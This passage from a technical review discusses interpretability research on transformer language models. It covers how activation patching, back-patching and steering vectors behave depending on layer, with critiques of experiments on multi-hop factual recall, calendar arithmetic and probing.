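Extra processing might also explain the gains, because a state copied from layer 25 into layer 5 passes through layers 6 to 25 a second time. To test this, Lepori and colleagues froze the copied state, holding it unchanged at every layer from the target up to the source. The word then gets no further processing, but its finished state is available to the question at much earlier layers. The gains were similar, so extra processing at that word is not the main cause. It may still contribute in places, since copying without freezing did better when the target was layer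 2 or 4.

All these gains depend on searching over layer combinations, because a question pair counted as solved if any tested combination produced two right answers. On the ambiguous words, the search raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, but no single pair of layers came close to that gain across the whole set. Copying late states into the very first layers regularly lowered accuracy.

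To test whether the gains came from luck, Lepori and colleagues added random noise to the word's state about 200 times per question pair, and accuracy rose only slightly. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the state. A state from many layers later probably differs from the original by far more, so the test may understate how often a large arbitrary change would succeed by chance. The frozen version is better evidence for a race than the size of the gains.

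### Two-step questions

The same problem can arise when a model has to recall two facts in a row. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can recall Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the prompt never names. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since it might answer these without identifying the bridge entity. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

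They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity could be read from a state. The table gives the average layers and the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct.

| Model and number of layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine": right answers, wrong answers | Final answer at the last position, right answers | Errors that some back-patch corrects: at "Imagine", at the last position |
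|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 32 | 8.9, 9.1 | 16.2 | 41%, 42% |
| Llama 2 13B, 40 | 7.7, 7.4 | 16.9 | 32%, 36% |
| Llama 3 8B, 32 | 8.9, 11.9 | 13.5 | 39%, 47% |
| Llama 3 70B, 80 | 27.1, 29.2 | 30.7 | 57%, 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B, 32 | 5.4, 4.9 | 14.1 | 66%, 56% |
| Pythia 12B, 36 | 5.0, 6.3 | 13.5 | 63%, 62% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the song title before the answer appeared at the last position. Attention knockout and two other tests suggest that information moves between these positions mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that the second lookup must use facts stored in the layers that remain. If only the lower layers hold the fact that Lennon's spouse is Ono, the model can answer a direct question about Lennon but still fail the two-step question. For the same reason, a weight edit that puts a new fact only in the lower layers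 could fail to affect the second step.

The evidence that failures come from a late first step is less consistent. The bridge entity appeared more than one layer later for wrong answers in three of the six models, but slightly earlier in two. Biran and colleagues also found that in five of the six models, information seemed to leave the song title too early in failures. In Llama 3 8B, it left at layer 7.5 on average for wrong answers and 10.2 for right ones. But a knockout counted for right answers only if it made the answer wrong, while any change in the generated text counted for wrong answers. The looser test used for wrong answers is likely to find an effect at earlier layers.

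The back-patching rates may also be inflated by chance. An error counted as corrected if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, the search would succeed on 39% of questions. The real chance rate is unknown because the main results include no random control. The same search preserved every answer that was originally right, but this is a weak check because only one of the hundreds of patches had to leave the answer intact.

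So the rates show the potential of back-patching, but a usable method would have to choose the layers in advance. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that having the model write out its steps would work far better.

At the last position, back-patching worked best when it moved states from upper layers to lower ones. This gives the second lookup access to facts in the lower layers, but it also gives the position more layers of processing. The experiment had no frozen version, so it can't separate the two effects. In all four Llama models, patching the last position corrected more errors than patching the song title, so the second step may fail more often than the first.

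### When the bridge entity wins

The second step can also fail for reasons other than late arrival. In *Hopping Too Late*, the correct answer had formed at the last position and was readable there in 33 to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong.

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) offer an explanation based on prompts in the opposite word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Llama2-7B answered 52.3% of 568 such questions about people correctly. For 42.4% it gave the bridge entity, which in this example is Mozart's mother Maria. For the remaining 5.3% it skipped the first relation, which in this example would mean naming Mozart's own spouse.

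The state at "mother" is the same whether the text continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is", because the causal mask hides what follows. In the upper layers, that state already favours "Maria". When the last position reads the state around layer 28, it receives a strong push towards "Maria" along with the information needed to find "Leopold". Yu and colleagues estimate that knowledge linking a person's features and a relation to an answer is spread over layers 20 to 31, so only the last few of these layers can use what arrives at layer 28. They raise the score of "Leopold", but by less than the direct push raises the score of "Maria".

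This partly supports the idea that the second step happens late. It also means an intervention could fix some errors by weakening the bridge entity in the upper layers, without bringing it to the last position any sooner.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

If a model works through a chain one step at a time, each bridge entity should appear before the entities that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on the 32-layer Llama 3 8B and the 28-layer GPT-J. Their questions had two to four steps, and they included only those for which the model answered both the whole chain and every single step correctly.

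| Model | Steps | First bridge entity at the subject, average layer | Final answer at the last position, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity at 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and it is the only reversal among the six averages in the table. At the last position, the entities were readable in reverse order, with the answer at layer 4.24 and the three bridge entities at 6.08, 13.18 and 19.43.

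Readings from such early layers are noisy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a Patchscope on a shallow state can produce near-random text, which often includes common names such as countries and cities. The measure records the first success, so a single accidental match counts. Liu and colleagues use a procedure from Biran and colleagues that inserts a state from one layer into each layer of the second prompt in turn and generates three outputs each time, which makes 96 attempts per state for a 32-layer model. If each attempt had a 1% chance of an accidental match, a state would appear to contain the entity 62% of the time.

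To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. The reversal remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they applied the filter to the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they applied it to each question separately.

The averages also cover different questions, because each includes only the cases in which the entity could be read. When compared within single questions, the answer came first in 69.8% of 116 four-step cases. It also came first in 37.2% of two-step cases, where the averages show no inversion. If most of that 37.2% is noise, the increase with more steps is better evidence than the four-step figure alone. The final answers in longer chains could also be more common, which would produce more accidental matches.

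Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. In the shallow layers, each position recalls many entities that fit the text so far, including some from late in the chain. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the answer from what has accumulated. The probability of the right answer is a sum over different routes:

$$P(\text{answer})\approx P(\text{chain})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{chain})+P(\text{direct})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{direct})+\dots$$

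A question that ends by asking for a continent has so few possible answers that "Europe" may become likely before the model has identified any person or country. Biran and colleagues filtered out questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. Liu and colleagues selected questions only by whether the model answered them correctly, so their set probably contains more questions that can be answered this way.

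To test whether the early recall affects the answer, the researchers replaced states in a normal run with states from a run in which the subject was corrupted with noise. In GPT-J, replacing shallow states near the end of the prompt lowered the answer's probability more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the states near the end had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. Llama 3 8B, which has the clearest inversion, is therefore also the model in which the early readings at the end of the prompt affect the answer least.

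On this account, back-patching works because it strengthens recall in the shallow layers, whether or not the first step was late. Existing back-patching results on two-step questions fit either explanation. The inversion is evidence against a strict rule that every bridge entity must form before the answer can appear, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that two-step questions often follow that order.

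### Whether longer chains use more layers

If each step takes some layers, a model should need more of its layers for longer chains of steps. Averages over whole answers did not show this increase, but patching experiments on the family stories from Curth and colleagues generally did.

Besides patching, the study applied the logit lens to the last position. In the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct relation began to appear as the top prediction several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for every chain length. These models also answered poorly, so they may not have been working through the chain.

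After Curth and colleagues retrained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on stories of up to ten steps, the correct answer appeared in later layers for stories with more steps, and the models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps. Models with only small adjustments to attention did no worse on these longer stories, and they solved stories of every length at similar depths. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had learned to use all their layers on the lengths seen in training, which left none for more steps.

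The trained models also combined relations at words inside the story, before the final question. The last position then needs fewer layers, because part of the chain is already complete when it starts to draw on earlier positions. This works only if the text presents the relations in an order that allows early combination.

### How many steps a stack of layers can chain

Theory gives two different answers to how many layers a chain needs, depending on whether the model can combine steps in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study a task in which the prompt contains a series of lookup tables $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and ends with a list of keys $w_1, w_2, \dots$. Each step needs both the previous result and a new key:

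$$i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell)$$

The tables come before the keys, and the table for the last step comes first. Under the causal mask, the positions that hold the tables can't see which entries the question will need, so they can't combine steps in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder-only model with $L$ layers can't chain $L$ such functions if

$$H\,d\,p\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per value and $n$ the prompt length. One more layer is enough to solve the task with a very small model. A model whose positions can attend in both directions needs a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of $L$, so the one-way rule causes the difficulty.

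The theorem concerns growth with prompt length and puts no practical limit on current models. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit values, the left side of the inequality is 65,536. Even for a single layer, the theorem would apply only to prompts of about $10^{77}$ tokens or more.

A model needs far fewer layers for chains whose steps it can combine in advance. In *k*-hop induction, the model repeats the step of an induction head *k* times, each time jumping to an earlier point in the text. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a decoder-only model that does this in $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, or six layers for 16 steps. It needs so few because the number of steps covered can double from layer to layer. Once every position has stored where one step leads, it can read the result stored at that point and so cover two steps, then four. Assuming an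 unproven conjecture, the paper also proves that the number of layers must grow with $\log k$ unless the model gets much wider.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, derives a lower bound on the number of layers needed for a similar task, such as finding *c* from "a = 3. b = a. c = b." A chain of $D$ steps needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers, so five steps need at least three. The proof assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that it then takes in all the information at those positions. Large language models solved chains of up to five equations almost perfectly. Small transformers trained from scratch learned a three-step version only when the training also rewarded the intermediate results.

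A model with 32 layers therefore has more than enough depth to chain two steps. Failures on two-step factual questions are more likely to come from where the facts are stored in the model. In the equations, every value is in the prompt, and attention in any layer can read it. But a fact about John Lennon may be available only in certain layers, so his name would have to reach the right position before those layers.

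### Feeding deep states back

Lepori and colleagues suggest adding connections that let the deep states of earlier tokens influence the shallow layers of later ones. Researchers have since tried several versions, including Yu and colleagues' back attention. In this method, the model first runs normally. One low layer then attends to the states of all higher layers at every position, and the model runs again with the result added to that layer's input. Training this addition at layer 6 of Llama 3 8B raised accuracy on two-step questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. On "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the added attention read mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as Yu and colleagues' account of the failure predicts.

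The comparison was with the original model, which had not been trained on the task, so some of the gain may come from the training alone. A fairer test used small models that were all trained on addition from scratch. A one-layer model scored 83.8%, the same model with back attention 93.8%, and a two-layer model 92.5%. Back attention unsurprisingly works about as well as a second layer, since it runs the single layer twice.

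Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T^2MLR*, instead carry a state from one token to the next. Let $x_t$ be the state at token $t$ before some chosen layer, $x_t^{\text{deep}}$ the state after a higher layer, and $R_t$ the carried state. In simplified form, the model computes

$$\hat x_t=x_t+g_1\odot x_t+g_2\odot W R_{t-1},\qquad R_t=\text{norm}\left(x_t^{\text{deep}}+R_{t-1}\right)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are learned gates that control each entry separately. Each carried state includes the one before it, so information can persist over many tokens. In pretraining, the gain was largest when the loop covered only 20% of the layers, in the middle of the network. Cai and colleagues also added the loop to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model with the same training but no loop.

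The loop adds at most about 8% overhead per token when generating text. It adds much more during training, because each carried state depends on the one before it. Cai and colleagues approximate the whole sequence of carried states with 16 repeated passes through the looped layers.

Tirosh and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary transformer at 135 million parameters. When both models trained on the same amount of text, the loop lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.30 to 19.92. With the same amount of computation, the ordinary model could train on 2.3 times as much text and reached a perplexity of 18.02.

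The paper's design, LIFT, avoids the repeated passes. It feeds the model's probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens into the next position, along with the token. During training, an existing language model supplies these probabilities in advance, so all positions can still train in parallel. At one billion parameters, LIFT reached a perplexity of 18.81, compared with 19.17 for an ordinary transformer using the same computation.

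The benefit was much larger on a task that requires a long chain of updates, tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary two-layer transformer solved sequences of at most 6 rearrangements, even with eight times the training. A two-layer LIFT model solved every length up to 16, the longest in training, and got 96% right at 32. Its training states came from a model that had learned the task one position at a time. When the states came instead from an ordinary transformer that couldn't solve 12 rearrangements, LIFT still solved 12 but failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

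In the "bank" example, the delay happens while the model reads the prompt, so feedback would have to operate there too. The model would then have to process the prompt one token at a time, which gives up much of the transformer's speed. When Tirosh and colleagues processed text in parallel with the feedback switched off, the perplexity of the one-billion-parameter model rose to 19.62, close to the 19.79 of an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text. A few repeated passes over the prompt reversed much of this increase.

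## How the layer of a patch changes its effect

When back-patching corrects an answer, it usually does so by putting a finished state into a layer where other positions can still read it. The effect of any patch likewise depends on what other positions have already read before the patch and on what the remaining layers do with the new state.

### What a patch replaces and what it leaves

A patch at position $i$ and layer $l$ replaces the vector $x_i^l$ with another vector $\tilde x$. The model then runs on from there, so position $i$ processes the new state in layers $l+1$ and above. The keys and values that other positions read from $i$ change only in those layers:

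$$k_i^m=\begin{cases}W_K^m\,x_i^{m-1} & m\le l\\[2pt] W_K^m\,\tilde x_i^{\,m-1} & m>l\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\tilde x_i^{\,l}=\tilde x$$

and likewise for the values. In layers 1 to $l$, later positions have read the original state. What they took from it is now part of their own states, and the patch doesn't remove it.

The layers above the patch can also partly undo it. Attention at position $i$ still reads the earlier words of the original prompt, which may bring back the old content. Later positions can pick up the old content from words in between that had already copied it.

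In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's name needs no further processing after layer 4.6 on average. They then kept the name's state from that layer in all higher layers, but replaced its states in the lower layers with those of another subject of the same type. The model answered incorrectly for 44.5% of facts, and Qwen3 8B did so for 56%. For these facts, later positions must have taken something they needed from the name in the lowest layers, so even a patch at layer 5 can come too late to change all the information they take from it.

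When a model generates several words after a patch, information from the original token can still affect the text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B a list of names with descriptions, ending in "x", and replaced the state at "x" with the state for "Paris Hilton" from the same layer. At layers 5 and 6, the model described a socialite and television personality. From layer 7 upward, it described a placeholder or a variable. The generated words can attend to "x" in the layers below the patch, where its original keys and values remain, and a patch in a higher layer leaves more of these in place.

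### A worked example

Suppose a 32-layer model is given the prompt "The capital of Italy is", and the last position reads the country in layers 15 to 20. Suppose also that each of these six layers adds 1 point to the score of the capital of the country it reads. Without a patch, "Rome" gets 6 points. The patch's new states come from the prompt "The capital of France is".

| Patch after layer | Patching the country: Paris, Rome | Patching the last position: Paris, Rome |
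|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 17 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 25 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |

If the patch replaces the country after layer 10, all six layers read "France". If the patch is applied after layer 17, three of them have already read "Italy", and only layers 18 to 20 read "France". If it is applied after layer 25, none of the remaining layers read the country.

After layer 10, the last position's state from the French prompt contains nothing about France and at most the request for a capital, which is the same in both prompts. Layers 15 to 20 therefore still add "Italy" after the patch. The state after layer 17 contains what layers 15 to 17 added about "France", and layers 18 to 20 then add "Italy". The state after layer 25 contains everything the French prompt supplied. If the source prompt had instead asked for the language of Japan, the patch after layer 10 could have changed the answer to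 "Italian", as in request-patching, provided the request had reached the last position by then.

Tracking only the top answer can make a transfer look more abrupt than it is. In the example, patching the country after layer 16 gives "Paris" 4 points and "Rome" 2, while patching it after layer 18 gives "Paris" 2 and "Rome" 4. The top answer switches within two layers, even though the transfer takes six. The difference between the two scores would show the gradual transfer, because it changes by 2 points per layer. The 2025 paper *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* patches the words of an instruction and locates the change by fitting two flat segments to each curve. This method returns a single boundary layer even when the change is gradual.

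In real models, information from different words can reach the last position at different layers. On calendar questions, which combine a starting day or month with a number to count forward, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that in a Llama model the number reaches the last position at layer 15, before the starting day does. Replacing the last position's state at that layer changed the number but kept the original day in 81% of cases. Patching the day at its own position stopped working after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appeared at the last position after about layer 18. Because the number always arrives first, the last position's state never contains the day without the number, so patching that whole state can't change only the day.

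In long reasoning texts, the effect of a patch shifts between positions in a similar way. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) patched two positions in distilled DeepSeek R1 models: a word in the reasoning that could flip the answer, and the token just before the answer. The effect of patching the reasoning word faded in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the token before the answer began to have an effect.

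### Calendar sums in three models

Haim and McNamee (2026) ran the broadest test of this exchange in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from January is", one for each combination of 12 intervals and 12 starting months. When only the scores of the twelve month names were compared, Llama answered 95% of the prompts correctly, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

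Instead of swapping whole states, they shifted a state by the difference between two averages. To change January into February at layer $L$, they added

$$V_L=\text{mean}\left(x^L\text{ at "February"}\right)-\text{mean}\left(x^L\text{ at "January"}\right)$$

to the state at "January". This keeps whatever is specific to the prompt. For the last position, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and used the difference between the averages of two groups.

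If $\gamma$ is the original answer and $\gamma'$ the intended new one, with $z$ for the scores before the change and $\tilde z$ for those after it, the measured shift is

$$C(\gamma,\gamma')=\left[\tilde z(\gamma')-\tilde z(\gamma)\right]-\left[z(\gamma')-z(\gamma)\right]$$

Suppose "March" scores 12 and "April" 8 before the change, and 9 and 11 after it. The shift is $(11-9)-(8-12)=6$, and the model now prefers April. A shift of 3 would leave March ahead by 1 point, so the measure can detect an effect even when the model's answer stays the same.

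Changing the starting month had a large effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and little afterwards, while changing the last position had a large effect only in roughly the last third. Months occur both as inputs and as answers, so changing the starting month could have directly promoted a month's name as the answer. Haim and McNamee ruled this out by changing the interval word instead, which had an effect in the same early layers. They found the same pattern with 49 prompts about weekdays and 144 about clock times. The layer at which the two effects were equal differed between the tasks by no more than 2.5% of the depth, or less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

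That crossing differs from the transfer boundary. In the worked example, the two patches have equal effects after layer 17, halfway through the transfer, which ends three layers later. The crossing also depends on how strong each intervention is. All three tasks are sums on a cycle with nearly the same wording, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

A further experiment changed only the direction of a state and kept its length. At the last position, the patch still worked in the upper layers, but at the input words it did very little in any layer. Changing only the length had no clear effect at either position. Haim and McNamee conclude that direction controls the prediction only in the later phase. The early result is puzzling, because giving "January" the direction of "February" before the first layer should have a large effect. It is almost the same as typing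 "February", since normalization removes most differences in length before attention is computed.

### Source layers and target layers

A patch can take a state from one layer and insert it at another, so the experimenter chooses two depths. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested every combination of the two layers on two-step questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", which may already represent Microsoft, and inserted it at the "of" after "CEO". They also blocked attention between the two halves of the question, so the inserted state was the only link between them.

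For most source layers, inserting the state at layers 6 to 16 worked best. Insertion also worked better on average when the target layer was no higher than the source layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late insertion fails because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" without information about the company. In this set-up, the patch also overwrites any information about "CEO" stored at the "of" position. After a patch in a high layer, few layers remain in which the model can attend to "CEO" again and then look up the person.

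The evidence for this range is limited. Vicuna 13B could answer both steps separately for only 46 of 1,104 questions, and 33 of these 46 begin by identifying a country from a food. The patch got 50% right, compared with about 20% for ordinary prompting, but it was credited with solving a question if any combination of layers worked. The range of 6 to 16 shows where successes were common for these questions in one model, and another kind of second step might need other layers.

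Another of their experiments used GPT-J and 1,453 examples. It inserted the state of an entity, such as a country, into a prompt that asks for one of its attributes. Success was again highest when both layers were in the lower to middle part of the network. High source layers did worse, probably because states there have shifted towards predicting the next word. High target layers also did worse, but the placeholder may be the cause here, because the test allowed up to 20 generated words. The two sweeps therefore peaked at the same depth for partly different reasons.

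### The right layer but the wrong direction

Even at a suitable position and layer, a partial change can fail because the same content has a different direction in another context. Yan studied this in Llama-3-8B's three-digit sums, editing the last position above the layer where transfer ends. For each digit value, Yan computed a direction $u$ from the difference between the average state of prompts whose answer has that digit and the average of those whose answer doesn't. An edit removes the old digit's direction and adds the new one's:

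$$x'=x-\beta\,u_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{new}}$$

If the answer is 423, replacing the direction for a tens digit of 2 with the direction for 5 should produce 453. This worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, and larger changes to the digit failed more often. The same happened with edits to the ones digit when the directions came from sums whose two tens digits add up to a number ending in a different digit.

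The mismatch between directions from different contexts grows with depth. For the sum of the two ones digits, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.94 (an angle of about 20 degrees) after layer 17 to 0.41 (about 66 degrees) after layer 28.

Yan found that the whole set of directions turns together. If the rows of $\Phi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Phi_c$ hold the directions for each digit value in the old and new contexts, written in a small number of dimensions, the best rotation is

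$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\left\|\Phi_{\text{ref}}R-\Phi_c\right\|_F$$

After this rotation, the similarity was at least 0.99 in every layer, and edits with the rotated directions worked nearly as well as edits with directions from the right context. Random rotations and rotations fitted to a different context failed. This shows that the angles between the digit directions are almost the same in each context. But fitting $R$ requires the directions of the new context, so the method can't edit a context whose directions haven't been measured.

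Changing the prompt's wording had a less consistent effect. Directions from the original prompt worked almost as well with two of three paraphrases, but much worse with the third. Swapping the whole state avoids the problem of context because the state includes its own hundreds digit, but for the same reason it can't change one digit alone.

### Readable information and ineffective patches

Probing and patching often identify different layers as important. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared them in vision transformers trained to count objects, where each image patch has its own position and the model reads its answer from a separate one. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the object positions affected the answer, although a probe could read the count there only poorly. The probe was over 90% accurate only in the final layers, where changing those activations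 no longer changed the answer. Changing the activations at the answer position flipped the prediction only in the final layers.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a similar gap for something a model has to infer. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, play both speakers in 28 research-planning conversations. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise and never mentioned their credentials. At the position just before a new turn, a probe identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8, but accuracy fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40. Accuracy for the speaker's own level, which the instructions state, stayed above 60% in every layer.

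They then took pairs of conversations in which only one participant's expertise differed, and added the difference between the two states at that position. With $p$ for the probability that a probe at the last layer gives to the other conversation's level, they measured

$$E(L)=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}}-p_{\text{original}}}$$

so an increase from 0.2 to 0.74, where the other conversation has 0.8, gives 0.9. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

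Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise early but uses it only past the midpoint. The rise alone doesn't establish this, because a patch at the last position must approach full effect as it nears the layer where the probe reads it. After a patch at layer 8, about 70 more layers can attend to the original conversation again, which still shows the original level of expertise. The model could also use the early information at other positions, which the experiment didn't patch.

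The final measurement is also weak because it uses a probe for the partner's level in layers where such probes barely beat chance. A high value may mean only that the final state has become more like that of the other conversation, which also differs in topic details and wording. Random changes of the same size had no comparable effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Late patches also replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, but the overall probabilities changed by only about $10^{-8}$ on the usual divergence measure. This could happen if one token had almost all the probability, in which case the patch would hardly change what the model writes.

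### Why early changes fade

An early change can also fade before it reaches the layer where researchers measure it. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, measured this in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify images. A linear probe on each layer estimated how far away each part of an indoor scene was. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi replaced only the component along the probe's direction $\hat w$ with its value from the other image:

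$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w+(x_{\text{other}}\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

The other 767 dimensions stayed the same. The table gives the share of the change that the probes of later layers still detected.

| Layer of the patch | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |

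Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes distance from the rest of the state, which still describes the original image. This is plausible, and a change to one direction is easier to undo than a swap of the whole state. But the change could also appear to fade because each layer has its own probe with its own direction. If the direction for distance turned by 83 degrees between two layers, the next probe would detect only about 12% of a change that was still fully present. Yan's digit directions do turn, at least between contexts. Comparing the directions of neighbouring probes would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also did not test whether the image classification changed, so it shows how long a change stays readable but not whether the model uses it.

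### What a null result at one layer can show

A correctly implemented patch that has no effect shows only that replacing that state alone doesn't change the chosen output on those prompts. The layer may still contain the information. If the patch is at an earlier position, later positions may have already received the information or may hold a second copy. If it is at the last position, the remaining layers may restore the original content.

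Patching other layers and positions can often distinguish these cases. If a patch at "Italy" works at layer 10 but fails at layer 25, and a patch at the last position works at layer 25, the information has probably moved to the last position by then. If patching "Italy" fails in every layer, the model may be using another word or several words at once. Patching all of those words together would test that.

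Backup routes make it especially risky to conclude that a layer plays no part. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for 80% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen3 8B. On average, these paths ended at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. They searched only some of the possible combinations of layers, so the true percentages may be higher.

Testing too few layers can also produce a false null. *Represented but misread* (2026), which exchanged states between a base model and a version with further training, warns that patches at two layers can miss a contribution confined to others. In its sweep of 12 layers, the states of the text being processed had no effect from layer 14 onward, while below layer 12 the difference between the models was spread over several groups of positions. Mixing the two models' states also produced effects of its own. When the trained model's states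 were inserted at layer 12, at the positions after the text, the base model's result was −0.48, compared with −0.04 for the trained model itself. An effect can therefore exceed the whole difference between the two runs, and opposing effects of this kind could cancel out.

Some null results come from the experiment itself. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a correct or an incorrect one-word answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, then patched states from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. Marín measured how much of the correct word's score this recovered, where 1 is full recovery. Average recovery was near 0 in every part of LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B, it reached 0.32 on one type of question, with a standard deviation of 0.96. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 on another type of question.

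In this design, the two runs differ only in the added word. The causal mask makes all earlier states identical, so replacing the whole state at that word turns the incorrect run into the correct one. Recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer, including the first. Marín treats the StableLM result as a coding error, arguing that a patch at the first layer can't recover the answer, and takes the other two results as evidence against a single decisive layer. But values near 0 are as suspect as 1.38, and the null result doesn't show where the model processes the answer.

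For the same reason, patching every position at once is uninformative. If two prompts have the same length, replacing all of one run's states after any layer with the other's reproduces the other run from there on. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids this by patching whole states only at the last token before the model's choice. Patching everything that differs is still a useful check on the code, since anything other than full recovery indicates a mistake, which can then be fixed before anyone interprets a null result.

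## How the layer of a steering vector changes its effect

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers compute once and add to the states of many prompts, whereas a patch copies a state from one particular run. Researchers usually steer to change a general behaviour, such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user, and they have to choose a layer, a strength and the positions to change. They often use the middle layer. Studies from 2026 show that this works for some behaviours and fails completely for others, and that steering can work at a layer where the model doesn't normally handle the concept.

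### How researchers build steering vectors

The most common method is difference of means. Researchers collect $N$ pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour and one not, and average the difference between their states after layer $l$. During a run, they add the result $s^l$ with a strength $\alpha$:

$$s^l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{l,+}-x_i^{l,-}\right),\qquad \tilde x^{\,l}=x^l+\alpha\,s^l$$

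A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Function vectors come from few-shot prompts, such as English words followed by their Spanish translations. As Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe the method, researchers average the output $\bar o_h$ of each attention head at the last position over many such prompts. They then add up the averages for a selected set of heads $H$:

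$$s_{\text{function}}=\sum_{h\in H}\bar o_h$$

The set contains the heads whose average outputs best restore the right answer when inserted into prompts with uninformative examples. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples should make the model translate. A task vector is simpler, because it is just the whole state at the last position of a prompt with examples. It replaces the state in a prompt without examples, much as in request-patching.

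The effect of a steering vector depends on the layer where it is added, partly because later layers use the vector in their own computations. If they didn't, it would stay in the running sum and reach the output step unchanged, and the choice of layer would hardly matter. The norms of the states also grow with depth, so the same vector makes up a smaller share of a later state. With difference of means, each layer has a different vector, so comparing layers also involves comparing different vectors.

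### Steering every position or only the last

Adding a vector at the last position changes what that position looks for, but not what the earlier positions offer. Adding it at every position also changes every value that attention reads. Leaving out normalization, a head in the next layer then outputs

$$W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\left(v_j+\alpha W_V s\right)=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j+\alpha\,W_O W_V s$$

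The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, so if every position carries the vector, the head contributes the full extra term regardless of which positions it attends to. If only the last position carries the vector, the extra term is multiplied by $a_{ii}$, the weight that position gives to itself, so a weight of 0.05 leaves one-twentieth of the term. In models where the first token is an attention sink with an extremely large state, normalization reduces the vector added there to almost nothing, so attention to that token contributes almost none of the extra term.

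The difference between the two methods depends on depth. Above the transfer boundary, neither patching the earlier words of a prompt nor adding a vector to them can change a one-token answer. Longer outputs are different because each new token attends to the ones before it. If researchers steer every generated token, the altered keys and values stay in the cache, and later tokens still attend to them after the steering stops.

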